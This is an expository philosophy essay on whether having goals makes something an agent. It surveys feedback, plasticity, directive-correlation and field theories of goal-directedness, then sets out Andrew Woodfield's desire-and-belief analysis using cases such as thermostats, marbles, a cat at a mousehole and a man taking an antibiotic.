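# Goal-directedness as a criterion of agency, and Woodfield's desire-and-belief model

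## What it means to say that a system has a goal

Behaviour is goal-directed when it is for the sake of some outcome. A swallow flies south in order to reach a warmer place, and a heat-seeking missile turns in order to hit an aircraft. Such descriptions raise the questions of what it is to have a goal, given that the outcome lies in the future and may never come about, and whether having goals is what makes a thing an agent, something that acts and does not merely undergo changes. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield examined the nature of goals in his book *Teleology* (1976), named after the study of ends and purposes. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Woodfield held that the core idea of goal-directedness is wanting to achieve something, and that a broader idea covers any process that arises from an inner state sufficiently like wanting.

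A person takes a pill to cure an infection. A rat presses a lever and gets food. A thermostat switches on the heating when the room cools. A marble rolls down the side of a bowl and settles at the bottom. Each process leads to a definite outcome, but most people would say that the person has a goal and is an agent, and that neither is true of the marble. The thermostat is harder to classify, because it is natural enough to say that it switches on the heating in order to keep the room warm, but much less natural to call it an agent. Philosophers disagree about the rat, partly because they disagree about what a goal is.

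Psychologists use "goal-directed action" in a narrower sense, which adds some confusion. They apply it only to behaviour that depends on the current value of an outcome and on knowledge that the action produces it. An insect flying towards light is goal-directed in the broad sense used in the older biological debate, but students of animal minds cite it as an example of behaviour that is not goal-directed. The psychological usage now dominates. Okasha found 14,105 articles from 1900 to 2021 with "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords, and only 198 of them were in biology journals.

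### Goals, end states and functions

An end state is where a process stops, or the condition it hovers around. A marble rolling in a bowl has one, and so does a pendulum that air resistance brings to rest. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau uses both to argue that a system can reliably reach an end state without having a goal. The marble gets to the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side, and returns there if someone flicks it, yet nobody thinks it is trying to do so. A system that returns to equilibrium can still have a goal, however. In mammals, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it, at rates that vary so as to keep the concentration near 90 per cent. Bedau accepts this as a genuine case of goal-directedness. It is therefore hard to tell from the course of a process whether its end state is a goal.

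A function is what a part or trait is for. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson contrasts the heart's pumping of blood, which is its function, with its throbbing sound, which is only an effect. Functions set a standard that a part can fail to meet. A diseased kidney that no longer filters the blood properly still has filtering as its function. Goals also set a standard, which is probably one reason why people confuse the two. But a thing can have a function without having a goal. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, since antlers do not do anything. He adds that the goal of a piece of behaviour is usually a goal of the whole organism too. If the swallow's flight has the goal of reaching a warmer place, so does the swallow. Functions do not always transfer to the whole organism like this. The difference matters for agency because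 a candidate agent must be something that could itself have the goal.

When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two may differ. The philosopher Larry Wright argued for this in 1973 with the example of freshwater plankton, which change their depth during the day. He claimed that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that experimenters can establish this by using artificial lamps to separate light from the things that normally vary with sunlight. He thought the movement's function is to keep the oxygen supply constant. Okasha agrees that light is the main cue, but points out that the leading hypothesis is that the movement helps plankton avoid predators, and that maintaining the oxygen supply is unlikely to be the reason for it. Wright's distinction still holds, since avoiding predators also differs from keeping the light constant.

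One might still object that being a cue for behaviour does not make something its goal. A person gets up from a chair when the doorbell rings, but not for the sake of the bell. The plankton are a better example of goal-directedness, because their movement keeps the light level steady rather than merely starting when the light changes. However, this shows that steady light is their goal only if a goal is whatever a behaviour keeps steady, and that assumption needs defending.

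Okasha is less persuaded by Wright's further suggestion that a function may be a later consequence of the goal. For example, foraging may lead to eating, and eating to survival. If natural selection favoured foraging because it led to survival, it also favoured foraging because it led to eating, so a biologist could call either eating or survival the function. Goal and function clearly differ only where the benefit accompanies the goal, as safety from predators accompanies dim light.

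### Goals and agency

In a very broad sense, anything that brings about a change is an agent, even a marble that knocks against another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, philosophers usually mean something much narrower: a being with the capacity for intentional action. "Intentional" here has its everyday meaning of "on purpose", though "deliberate" is less ambiguous. This standard view has roots in Aristotle and Hume and took its current form from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s.

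It allows that agents do many things they never meant to do. Suppose someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. Anscombe and Davidson treat this as a single event, deliberate under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar". It counts as an action because it is deliberate under at least one description. They also tied acting deliberately to acting for a reason. The person with the infection wants to get well and believes that taking the pill will achieve this. Davidson at first held that having an intention is just having a desire and a belief of this kind. Most philosophers of action now think that intentions are something more, because of the part they play in long-term planning and in guiding an action once it is under way.

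The standard view is demanding when applied to other creatures. Davidson thought that only beings with language have beliefs and desires, which would exclude the rat. Few scientists who study animal behaviour agree with him, but there are still organisms to which hardly anyone would ascribe a belief. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of such elementary forms of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues tried in 2009 to define a "minimal agency" that would fit these organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a minimal agent as a unified thing, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. A bacterium meets this definition without needing to represent its goal, which is to go on existing.

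Defining agency this broadly makes it hard to generalise about agents. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, points out that few interesting generalisations hold across a category running from insects to adult humans. She is discussing creatures whose behaviour is guided by states that are about things, and including bacteria makes the problem worse. A philosopher can avoid some of the dispute by treating deliberate action as one kind of agency among several, but that leaves open what the kinds have in common.

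One view is that goals are necessary for agency, so nothing without a goal is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues build this into their definition, and O'Brien comes close to it by requiring that an intentional agent be capable of purposeful behaviour. This view rules out the marble as an agent but doesn't settle whether the thermostat is one. People who whistle while they work also pose a problem for it because, as O'Brien notes, they seem to act purposefully without having a purpose in mind. One could reply that whistling the tune is itself the goal, but then "having a goal" may mean little more than "doing something".

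Treating goals as *sufficient* for agency is a much stronger claim. It implies that a thermostat is an agent if it has a goal and, more strangely, that the same is true of the system of kidneys and muscles that regulates water in the blood. In *Teleology*, Tugby calls thermostats goal-directed, but he does not think that scientists who explain things by their functions imply that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent. The claim that goals suffice looks defensible only if having a goal requires more than the kind of regulation that kidneys and muscles perform. The obvious candidate is an inner state that is about the outcome, and an account like Woodfield's would have to show that having a goal requires such a state.

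Agency might instead come in degrees, depending on how goal-directed a system is. A system that can reach its goal from more starting points and past more obstacles would be more of an agent. There would then be no need for a yes-or-no answer about whether a thermostat is an agent. But this scale may not measure agency. The human body keeps its temperature near 37 degrees in a wide range of conditions, yet this does not seem to make its temperature control system more of an agent than a clumsy rat.

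### Intentional, deliberate, conscious, aware

Much of the disagreement about simple creatures turns on what "having a goal in mind" involves, and the phrase covers several different things.

Philosophers call a state *intentional* when it is about something or directed at something. Beliefs and desires are the usual examples. O'Brien also considers a bee whose inner state registers that nectar is nearby, and she grants for the sake of argument that this state is about nectar. That would not settle whether the bee flies to the nectar on purpose or feels anything as it flies.

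*Deliberate* describes what someone does. The person who turned on the light did not alert the burglar deliberately, although they were fully awake and had many beliefs and desires at the time.

A state is *conscious* when there is something it is like to be in it. O'Brien imagines a hungry cat that sees a pigeon, feels excitement and begins to stalk it, then notices a large dog, feels fear and retreats. The cat's feelings help to cause its behaviour, but the cat does not compare options or judge that going on would be a mistake. A child does both when they reach for an apple, realise that it belongs to a friend and decide to leave it.

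*Awareness of the goal* means noticing that one has it. A conscious driver who is absorbed in a conversation can change gear in order to get home without thinking of that goal at the time. Defenders of the standard theory of action, which explains actions by the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause them, accept such cases because they do not require an agent to consider those states in conscious reasoning.

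A goal could therefore be intentional without being conscious. Okasha considers this commonplace in cognitive science, where researchers routinely ascribe representations to parts of an organism without suggesting that the organism experiences them. O'Brien, by contrast, tentatively suggests that what unites the cat, the child and the adult human as intentional agents is that there is something it is like to be each of them, though she concedes that artificial agents without experience may be a counterexample.

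### What an account of goals has to do

Theorists broadly agree on which cases are difficult for a definition of goals, but not on how to handle them. The most familiar case is a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A theorist must either exclude it or explain why including it does no harm. Tugby suggests that the marble may be goal-directed to a very low degree, since it returns only within a narrow range of circumstances and will not climb into the bowl from the table. Bedau, following the philosopher Ernest Nagel, thinks that this makes the concept useless, because nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would then have a goal. Defining a goal as an end state that interests somebody does not help either, because undiscovered organisms presumably have goals that interest nobody, and caring where a marble stops does not give it a goal. Despite Bedau's objection, Tugby's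 suggestion still seems to work as a way of ranking systems, but it does not separate agents from everything else.

A system can have a goal and fail to achieve it. A person who takes a pill to get well has that goal even if the pill does nothing against the infection, and a machine may overshoot its target every time. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, asks what distinguishes a system that never reaches its goal from one that has no goal. Goals whose object does not exist are even harder to explain, as when a salmon swims towards its native stream after the stream has dried up. A theorist cannot treat this goal as a relation between the fish and its destination, because the destination no longer exists.

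Observed behaviour may also leave unclear which outcome is the goal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its posture fits the hypothesis that it is after a mouse and the hypothesis that it is after a bird equally well. The problem remains when behaviour succeeds. When the rat presses the lever, it produces a click, a food pellet, a fuller stomach and a slightly better chance of survival, and we cannot tell from a single press which of these was the goal. Okasha insists on distinguishing what makes a process goal-directed from how people can tell that it is. Given this distinction, the cat could have a definite goal that observers cannot see, but only if the goal depends on something besides the behaviour observed so far, such as a state inside the cat or what the cat would do if a mouse appeared.

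The oldest worry is that explaining an action by its goal can seem to make the future cause the past, since saying that someone took a pill in order to get well explains an earlier event by a later one. Tugby replies that such explanations do not require the later event to happen. A knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and a cutting that never takes place cannot cause anything. This removes the backwards cause but leaves open which present fact explains the earlier event. Garson describes the usual answer for human beings: when someone exercises for the sake of health, the cause is the person's present representation of health, together with other beliefs and desires, rather than future health itself. This answer fits the pill-taker well but does not fit the plankton or the thermostat, at least not obviously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological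 Notions in Biology* reproduces the biologist Ernst Mayr's list of complaints against teleology, which includes both backwards causation and the attribution of mind where there is none. A theorist who escapes the first charge by appealing to representations is exposed to the second, and must either restrict goals to creatures with minds or explain what in a thermostat or a drifting plankton could play the role that the thought of getting well plays in a person.

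## Goals as patterns of behaviour and feedback

Externalist theories of goals avoid attributing minds to thermostats. They define goal-directed behaviour by what a system does, without referring to its inner states. If such a theory is right, an experimenter can observe a system's goals without knowing how it works inside. The experimenter can move the target, block the usual route or start the system somewhere else, and see whether it still reaches the same outcome. Tugby points out that this helps anyone who defines a part's function as its contribution to the goals of the whole. Their definition would be circular if they had to know what the parts were for before they could discover the goals.

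The same test applies to people, animals and machines. A missile that turns when its target turns behaves much like a falcon chasing its prey, and it would be odd if "goal" meant something different in each case. An externalist can explain this behaviour by ordinary causes acting forwards in time, without supposing that the missile has thoughts. The strongest case for the view is that it offers one testable definition and avoids the two traditional charges against teleology.

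### Negative feedback

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A system has feedback when some of its output returns to it as input. Feedback is negative when it counteracts a departure from some level and positive when it amplifies the departure.

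Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees in a room that is at 18. Inside it, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes, switching the heating on at 19.5 degrees or below and off at 20.5. The room warms by one degree every ten minutes with the heating on and cools by half a degree every ten minutes with it off. The heating comes on and takes 25 minutes to bring the room to 20.5. The room then cools for 20 minutes, the heating comes on again for ten, and the cycle repeats.

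Now someone opens a window, and the room loses an extra half degree every ten minutes. It cools from 20.5 to 19.5 in ten minutes instead of 20, and the heating needs 20 minutes instead of ten to bring it back. The heating therefore runs for two thirds of the time rather than one third, and the room stays within half a degree of 20. The thermostat compensates without detecting the window, because the temperature controls the heating and the heating affects the temperature. If an electrician wired the switch backwards, so that the heating came on when the room was too warm, the room would get hotter.

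This account seems to exclude the marble that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl. Rosenblueth and his colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful only if it was active, meaning that the object itself supplied the energy for it, and the marble's energy comes from whoever flicked it. Nor does the marble have a part that detects where it is. Tugby thinks it clear that marbles and pendulums are not feedback mechanisms. But the marble's position determines the force on it, and the force changes its position, so an engineer could draw this as a loop too. We have to look at how the system is built to find out that it lacks a separate detector. The feedback theory is therefore less externalist than its behavioural terms suggest. According to Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983), who reviewed Woodfield's *Teleology*, Woodfield treated it as a kind of internalist theory.

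Rosenblueth and Wiener may not have objected to counting a few simple objects as goal-directed. In a 1950 paper, they gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples.

### Plasticity and directive correlation

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite focused more on behaviour. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), he defined the *variancy* of a system's behaviour with respect to a given outcome as the set of conditions the system might meet in which its behaviour would end in that outcome. The behaviour is plastic if this set has more than one member. A falcon's hunting is plastic because the falcon can catch its prey from many starting points and in many kinds of terrain.

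The marble passes this test, and so does a pendulum that comes to rest from any starting height. According to the reviewers, Woodfield also objected that different goals may end in the same state. If the rat's click and food pellet always come together, they have the same variancy, so we cannot use Braithwaite's definition to determine which one the rat was after.

Plasticity also ignores whether the system does anything to suit its circumstances. A large enough bomb destroys its target wherever the target is standing, but nobody would say that it aims. Gerd Sommerhoff's *directive correlation*, from his *Analytical Biology* (1950), deals with this problem. It involves an outcome G, a state of the environment E, the system's response R, and an earlier circumstance C that affects both E and R. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to G, if three things are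 true:

- C could have taken other values within some range, and each would have produced a different E and a different R.
- Each E, together with the R that the same value of C produces, leads to G.
- No E leads to G when it occurs with the R that belongs to a different value of C.

A value c produces E(c) and R(c), and G follows from E(c) and R(c′) if and only if c = c′.

One example is a gun that can aim left or right at a target that can go left or right. Here C is the direction the target was heading in when the gun's radar detected it.

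| | Gun aims left | Gun aims right |
|---|---|---|
| **Target goes left** | Hit | Miss |
| **Target goes right** | Miss | Hit |

Because the target's heading determines both where the target goes and where the gun aims, the result is always one of the two hits. A gun bolted in place facing left would have the same table, but would hit only when the target happened to go left. Its aim would not have changed if the target had gone right, so it has no directive correlation. The bomb also fails the definition, because it destroys the target whatever the pairing. The definition covers what would have happened as well as what did, so it can apply to a single shot.

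The marble also seems to fit the same table. If a flick moves it to the left side of the bowl, the force on it points right, and if a flick moves it to the right side, the force points left. The marble would not return to the bottom if a displacement to the left came with a force to the left. The same is true of the pendulum. To exclude both, the definition must require that the displacement and the force could have varied independently. Tugby traces this kind of requirement back to Sommerhoff.

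The table also doesn't help distinguish goals that share an end state. If every hit makes a loud bang, we can replace "hit" with "bang" and "miss" with "silence", and the gun's aim is then directively correlated with respect to making a noise. When a gun with a bent sight always lands its shells two metres to the left of the target, landing them there would count as its goal. If there is no target, no pairing of target and aim produces a hit, although a gunner might still be searching for a target.

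### Nagel's independent variables

Ernest Nagel developed the most careful theory of this type, which he called the system-property view. He started with a system in its goal state, G, and listed the parts whose condition affects whether it stays there. Suppose one part changes in a way that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is goal-directed if the other parts change in ways that keep it in G or bring it back. The disturbance can also come from the environment.

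His main example is the system of kidneys and muscles that regulates water in the blood, with the normal concentration as G. When the animal drinks, the concentration would rise well above G if the kidneys and muscles continued at the same rate. Instead, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less. After heavy sweating, they do the opposite. The system shows persistence because it compensates for disturbances, and plasticity because it can reach G from above or below.

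Nagel knew that marbles and pendulums also have these properties. He therefore added that the variables governing the system must be independent, so that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, whose spinning arms control how much steam enters an engine. With the governor disconnected, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the arms. By contrast, the laws of motion determine the force on a marble from its position in the bowl.

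However, a working governor does tie the arms to the engine's speed. Bedau cites Woodfield's objection that requiring disturbances and corrections to be independent excludes most genuine goal-directed systems, since they work by matching one to the other. In reply to Woodfield, Nagel revised the condition in 1977 to require that the variables be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau answers that the marble in the bowl then qualifies as goal-directed again. If someone smashes the bowl, displacement no longer produces a restoring force, just as disconnecting the governor frees the arms from the engine.

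Bedau tries several other readings of the condition, but none works. Requiring two independent influences of any kind would count a pendulum as goal-directed if it hung on a rubber band whose length varied with the temperature. If both influences must help to restore the equilibrium, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet still qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring the restoring influences to be coordinated would exclude the magnet, but it would also exclude Nagel's own example, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond separately to the water in the blood. Requiring complicated causal connections does not help either, because a pendulum whose length depended on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge would meet that requirement without being goal-directed.

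These examples depend on the conviction that no pendulum has a goal. Nagel shared that conviction, so it is fair to use it against him, but it may be open to revision. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, quotes Nagel's remark that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and that these were reclassified as knowledge improved. Nagel left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis. Someone who takes this seriously could accept that marbles have very modest goals, but would then have to give up the idea that having a goal makes something an agent.

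Bedau's own explanation is that the marble's behaviour does nobody any good. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance resembles a marble in a bowl. The physics is the same, but the marble's movements now help the animal to stay upright, and it seems natural to say that they serve a goal. Woodfield had considered rescuing the externalist theory in a similar way, by requiring a goal to be both a focus of plastic behaviour and a beneficial activity of a natural kind, such as eating, drinking or storing food. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues report that he then rejected this proposal with the example of a calf whose genetic abnormality makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. Sucking the tail does the calf no good, but it is still the calf's goal.

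If the calf ignored a teat placed in front of it and went back to the tail, it would be hard to say that it was really after a teat and kept missing. Bedau allows for goals that someone merely believes or intends to be valuable, but this would cover the calf only if it had such an attitude to the tail.

### Goals that are never reached

According to the reviewers, Woodfield argued against Braithwaite using Larry Wright's example of a fish that struggles in a net and never gets out. The fish's behaviour is directed at escape but does not achieve it, so observing this episode could never reveal the plasticity that Braithwaite required.

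The obvious reply is that the fish would have swum out if the net had had a hole in it. Israel Scheffler had already discussed a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. Presumably the dog would leave if the door opened, even if the door never does. Tugby notes that Woodfield himself set out this reply on Braithwaite's behalf, saying that the behaviour would have ended in the goal if there had been no obstacles. This seems to be the best option for an externalist, since it still refers only to behaviour.

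Tugby argued in 2024 that it nonetheless fails, for the same reasons that philosophers have failed to define dispositions such as fragility in terms of what things would do. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a device that cuts off the power the instant anything touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Tugby adapts Scheffler's example of the cat at the mousehole. If a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer the cat some salmon, and it would lose interest in the mouse. The cat has the goal of catching a mouse, even though it would not catch one if one appeared.

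Tugby considers adding that the cat must keep the relevant physical and psychological properties while it pursues the mouse. This repairs the example, but a theory that refers to the cat's psychological properties is no longer externalist. The addition also doesn't solve other cases. Suppose that a bird of prey always wounds its victims when it means to kill them, because their shadows confuse it. The bird's actual and hypothetical behaviour both suggest that its goal is to wound. Scheffler used the cat to raise the opposite problem: the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it was not crouching there for cream.

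Woodfield's clause about obstacles is difficult to make precise. A complete list of possible obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the theory becomes the empty claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. Referring to "ideal conditions" instead does not help. Suppose it is freezing outside, and the dog in the cave puts its nose out and decides to stay. To know whether the cold makes conditions less than ideal, we need to know what the dog's goal was.

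An externalist might settle for what the system would do in *most* circumstances, as some philosophers have proposed for dispositions. This deals with the salmon and the cold weather, which are unusual, but not with the bird, which would miss in most circumstances, or with the cream. Tugby doesn't claim to have shown that no definition of this kind could work, but he raises the further difficulty of explaining what makes it true that the dog would leave. If the answer is that it wants to get out, the goal explains the hypothetical behaviour rather than the other way round. This seems right for the dog but is less convincing for a thermostat, where the wiring explains what would happen if the room cooled.

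Tugby instead treats goal-directedness as a real power of certain complex systems. This would explain how a system can fail to reach its goal, since it could be directed at an outcome that never occurs, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. But he admits that it is unclear how the theory applies to impossible goals, since nothing has the power to do the impossible. The theory also takes directedness as basic, so it does little to explain what directedness consists in.

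### Woodfield's objection to feedback

Even if feedback theorists could handle all these cases, Woodfield thought they were answering the wrong question. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues, who agree with him, report his argument that negative feedback explains how a system must control its behaviour to achieve a goal, not what it is for the system to have one. The theory presupposes the concept of a goal and adds a hypothesis about control. Okasha reports that Mayr took a similar view, holding that feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise but is not its essence.

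The fish also shows that some goal-directed behaviour is not under feedback control. It is partly just thrashing about, so not all its movements respond to information from its surroundings. It does not continuously sense and correct errors, but it is still trying to escape. Woodfield accepted, however, that most goal-directed behaviour is under feedback control.

A defender could reply that explaining how something works sometimes does tell us what it is. Physicists discovered that the temperature of a gas is a matter of the average energy of its molecules, and this is now accepted as explaining what temperature is, not just how gases become hot. Perhaps feedback is to goals as molecular motion is to temperature. This is a good reply to the general form of Woodfield's objection, but such an identification has to fit the clear cases, including the fish. The defender could point to feedback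 on a longer timescale, since the fish would presumably stop thrashing once it was free. However, a wind-up toy that switches off when it leaves the table would pass that test too.

Thermostats are a problem for Woodfield, because they have feedback and we readily say that they are trying to keep the room warm. He was prepared to deny that they have goals. He explained our way of talking partly by the thermostat's function, which is to keep the temperature steady. Someone built it to do that, and we wrongly project the builder's purpose onto the device. We speak differently about the marble because nobody made it to sit at the bottom of a bowl.

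But the designer's purposes can't be the whole explanation. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon might persistently hunt down people whom its designer never meant to harm. We would naturally say that the weapon was after them, and this goal could not come from the designer. Tugby adds that a system might have the right organisation by accident, without a designer. Woodfield could say that in such cases we project the purposes of hunters in general onto the weapon because it moves as they do. That is possible, but it makes attributing the goal depend largely on resemblance in behaviour, which was the externalist's starting point.

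Another objection is that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. Several European philosophers made this criticism of cybernetics in the mid-twentieth century, and Nahas (2025) revives it in *Organisms as Agents*. He argues that artefacts have purposes only because agents make or use them. If he is right, we can't use goals to find out which things are agents, because we would need to identify the agents first. The rogue weapon is also a problem for his view, unless hunting the wrong people is merely something it does and not a goal.

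Some feedback theorists have tried to meet the objections by adding an inner representation. In 1979 Frederick Adams proposed that a system compares its feedback with a representation of the goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. This accounts for failure, because the dial can point to 20 degrees even if the boiler is broken and the room never reaches that temperature. It also accounts for missing objects, which are otherwise a serious problem for feedback theories because a torpedo can't receive a signal from a ship that doesn't exist. Tugby doubts that anything in a thermostat literally represents a temperature. Whether or not he is right, Adams's proposal places the goal inside the system rather than in its behaviour.

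### Fields around the system

In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock argue instead that a larger field surrounds and guides every goal-directed thing. A homing torpedo, for example, moves through the sound that spreads out from a ship. Because the sound is there wherever the torpedo goes, it can correct the torpedo's course after a deflection, which accounts for persistence. The sound can also guide the torpedo from any starting point within range, which accounts for plasticity.

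Their other examples are biological. A dung beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. It uses the Milky Way to correct its course over uneven ground. In an embryo, no single cell contains information about its place in the whole, but cells together secrete substances whose concentration varies by region. In an early fruit fly embryo, these gradients span the whole body and guide its division into segments. McShea and Babcock think that this undermines the contrast between internal and external guidance, since the gradients lie outside each cell but inside the embryo. They also expect fields in the nervous system to have a role in human wants and intentions.

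The theory includes the external causes that accounts of internal mechanisms leave out. A sunflower's internal mechanisms could not track the sun without sunlight, so describing only the stem would explain only part of the behaviour. The theory also predicts that removing the field, in this case the sunlight, will stop the behaviour or send it off course, which researchers can test.

As an account of what it is to have a goal, the field account faces several of the earlier difficulties. Gravity surrounds the marble and directs it to the bottom of the bowl from anywhere on the side, so the marble seems to count as goal-directed. Tugby names McShea and Babcock among those whose work supports treating such a marble as goal-directed to a low degree, so they may accept this result. It is harder to see what field could guide a cat to a mouse that isn't there. Woodfield's objection also seems to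 apply to fields as much as to feedback, because the Milky Way explains how the beetle keeps to a straight line but not why it is leaving the pile. Another beetle could use the same stars to walk towards the pile, so the difference between their goals would have to lie in the beetles or in their past.

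## Woodfield's desire-and-belief model

If two beetles steer by the same stars, one away from the dung and the other towards it, the obvious way to tell their goals apart is to say that they want different things. Woodfield's theory is a careful version of this idea, and Quilici Gonzales and colleagues report that he regarded it as the traditional view. They describe it as mentalist because it explains goals by attributing mental states, which makes it one kind of internalist theory.

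### Taking teleological descriptions literally

Woodfield began with sentences he called *teleological descriptions*. These have the form "S does B in order to bring about G", where S is a system, B is its behaviour and G is an outcome, as in "The man ran to catch the train". Phrases such as "so as to" and "for the purpose of" also mark them. Woodfield picked these sentences out by their wording alone, before considering what they meant. He then assumed that some of them are literally true and looked for the necessary and sufficient conditions for their truth. Starting from the wording makes it harder for a theorist to leave out awkward cases, although he may still deny that those sentences are true, as Woodfield did with sentences about thermostats.

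The assumption that some teleological descriptions are literally true needs defending. Woodfield recognised that most philosophers and scientists since the Renaissance had thought teleological explanations obscure and animistic, because they seem either to credit things with minds or to bring in a supernatural being to direct events. He used *projectionism* to mean the view that teleological descriptions project onto things a property they lack. Okasha distinguishes projectionists who want to remove such descriptions from science from those who keep them as a useful heuristic. Woodfield rejected projectionism as a general view because he thought that "in order to" had to correspond to something objective in the thing described.

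Woodfield's assumption that a goal attribution can be mistaken is hard to dispute for human action. If a man was running away from a wasp, he did not run to catch the train, even if he caught it. Anyone who says otherwise is mistaken about him, and a projectionist would have to explain what the mistake is. The assumption is weaker for plants and machines, where there may be nothing to be mistaken about. Woodfield appealed to projection to explain why people say that thermostats have goals, so his disagreement with the projectionists was about how far projection extends.

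### Benefit and the calf

Woodfield tried to repair the externalist theory before defending his own, although Tugby cites him among those who doubt that having a goal requires plasticity. The repaired theory requires a goal to be a beneficial activity as well as a focus of plastic behaviour, so only actions could be goals. A squirrel could have the goal of burying nuts but not, strictly speaking, the goal that there be nuts underground. Woodfield then added subsidiary and derived goals, which would presumably cover actions such as digging the hole.

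The calf that sucks the cow's tail is a counterexample to these additions too, because its goal does not fit any of the added categories. Woodfield made the calf up, but his argument does not require such an animal to exist. He objected that the externalist theory mistakes a contingent truth for a necessary one. Perhaps every animal that has ever lived has had mostly beneficial goals, because natural selection tends to eliminate animals that don't. But this fact about evolution would not explain what it is to have a goal. Similarly, even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, having kidneys is not part of what it is to have a heart.

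An externalist could reply that biologists study actual animals and have no use for a definition that covers imaginary ones. This is reasonable if the aim is to find a reliable sign of goals, but Woodfield wanted to know what makes a teleological description true. His argument also does not really depend on an imaginary animal, since people pursue plenty of goals that do them no good. We can say that someone went out to buy cigarettes without finding a benefit in smoking.

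The externalist might instead treat the calf's behaviour as a defective instance of a beneficial kind, namely feeding. But it could also be a defective instance of grooming, or of whatever calves do to get their mothers' attention. The natural way to decide is to ask what the calf is trying to do, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

### The simple analysis

Woodfield proposes that S does B in order to bring about G when S does B *because* S wants G and believes that B contributes to G. In his example, as the reviewers give it, a man called Peter takes an antibiotic in order to cure his flu. According to the simple analysis, Peter takes the antibiotic because he wants to cure his flu and believes that taking an antibiotic will contribute to curing it.

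Antibiotics do not work against flu, which is caused by a virus, so Peter's belief is false. He still took the antibiotic in order to cure his flu, and the analysis gives this result because it requires only that he has the belief. He may also think that the antibiotic will merely help, alongside rest and hot drinks, since he need only believe that taking it "contributes".

The word "because" is essential. Suppose that Peter wants to cure his flu and believes that antibiotics help, but takes this one only because a friend has bet him that he can't swallow it without water. He has the desire and the belief, but they don't explain why he took the antibiotic, so curing his flu was not his goal in taking it. Peter may also be sure that the antibiotic will upset his stomach, but this side effect is not his goal because he doesn't want it.

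This simple formula deals with most of the cases that caused trouble for externalist theories. A salmon can want to reach a stream that no longer exists. The cat at the mousehole is after a mouse if it wants a mouse, whatever it would do if a bowl of cream appeared. The bird of prey that always wounds its victims has the goal of killing them, because it wants them dead. Even if the rat's click and food pellet always come together, the rat may want one and be indifferent to the other. In each case the desire can be more specific than the behaviour. An observer may therefore be unable to tell which desire the animal has, a drawback Woodfield can accept.

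### The full analysis

Woodfield found counterexamples to the simple analysis and added further conditions to exclude them. In the full analysis, Peter took the antibiotic in order to cure his flu if he took it because:

- he wanted to cure his flu and believed that taking an antibiotic would contribute to curing it;
- this desire and belief started and sustained a desire to take an antibiotic;
- the desire to take an antibiotic joined with a belief that the time was right;
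- this produced an inner state that controlled his taking of the antibiotic.

A variation on the story shows why the additions are useful. Suppose that Peter wants to be cured and believes that antibiotics would help, but has decided against them because he is allergic. Worrying about this makes him so anxious that he starts chewing whatever is in his hand, which happens to be the tablet. His desire to be cured and his belief about antibiotics have caused him to take one, so he seems to satisfy the simple analysis, but he did not take it in order to cure his flu. The full analysis excludes the case because he never wanted to take an antibiotic.

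The original desire and belief must also *sustain* this further desire. Suppose Peter recovers halfway through the course and knows it, but keeps taking the tablets because he has grown fond of their sweet coating. His wish to be cured started his desire for the tablets and is therefore part of the history of today's dose. But it no longer sustains that desire, so he takes today's tablet for the taste.

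The belief that the time is right explains why someone can want to do something for hours before doing it. If Peter's doctor has told him to take the tablets with lunch, his desire to take one may begin at eight in the morning, but he may not act on it until noon. The condition would also exclude a case in which he absent-mindedly swallows a tablet at ten while still thinking it is too early. It is less clear that this is the right result, since one could say that he took the tablet to cure his flu but took it too soon.

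Finally, suppose that at noon Peter decides it is time to take his tablet, puts it between his lips and reaches for a glass of water. He is so relieved to be starting the treatment that he gasps and swallows the tablet by accident. He had the right desires and beliefs, and they caused him to swallow it, but nothing controlled the swallowing. If he had been in control and the tablet had slipped, he would have caught it or picked it up. Philosophers of action call such accidental routes from desire to behaviour deviant causal chains, and it is doubtful whether requiring control excludes all of them.

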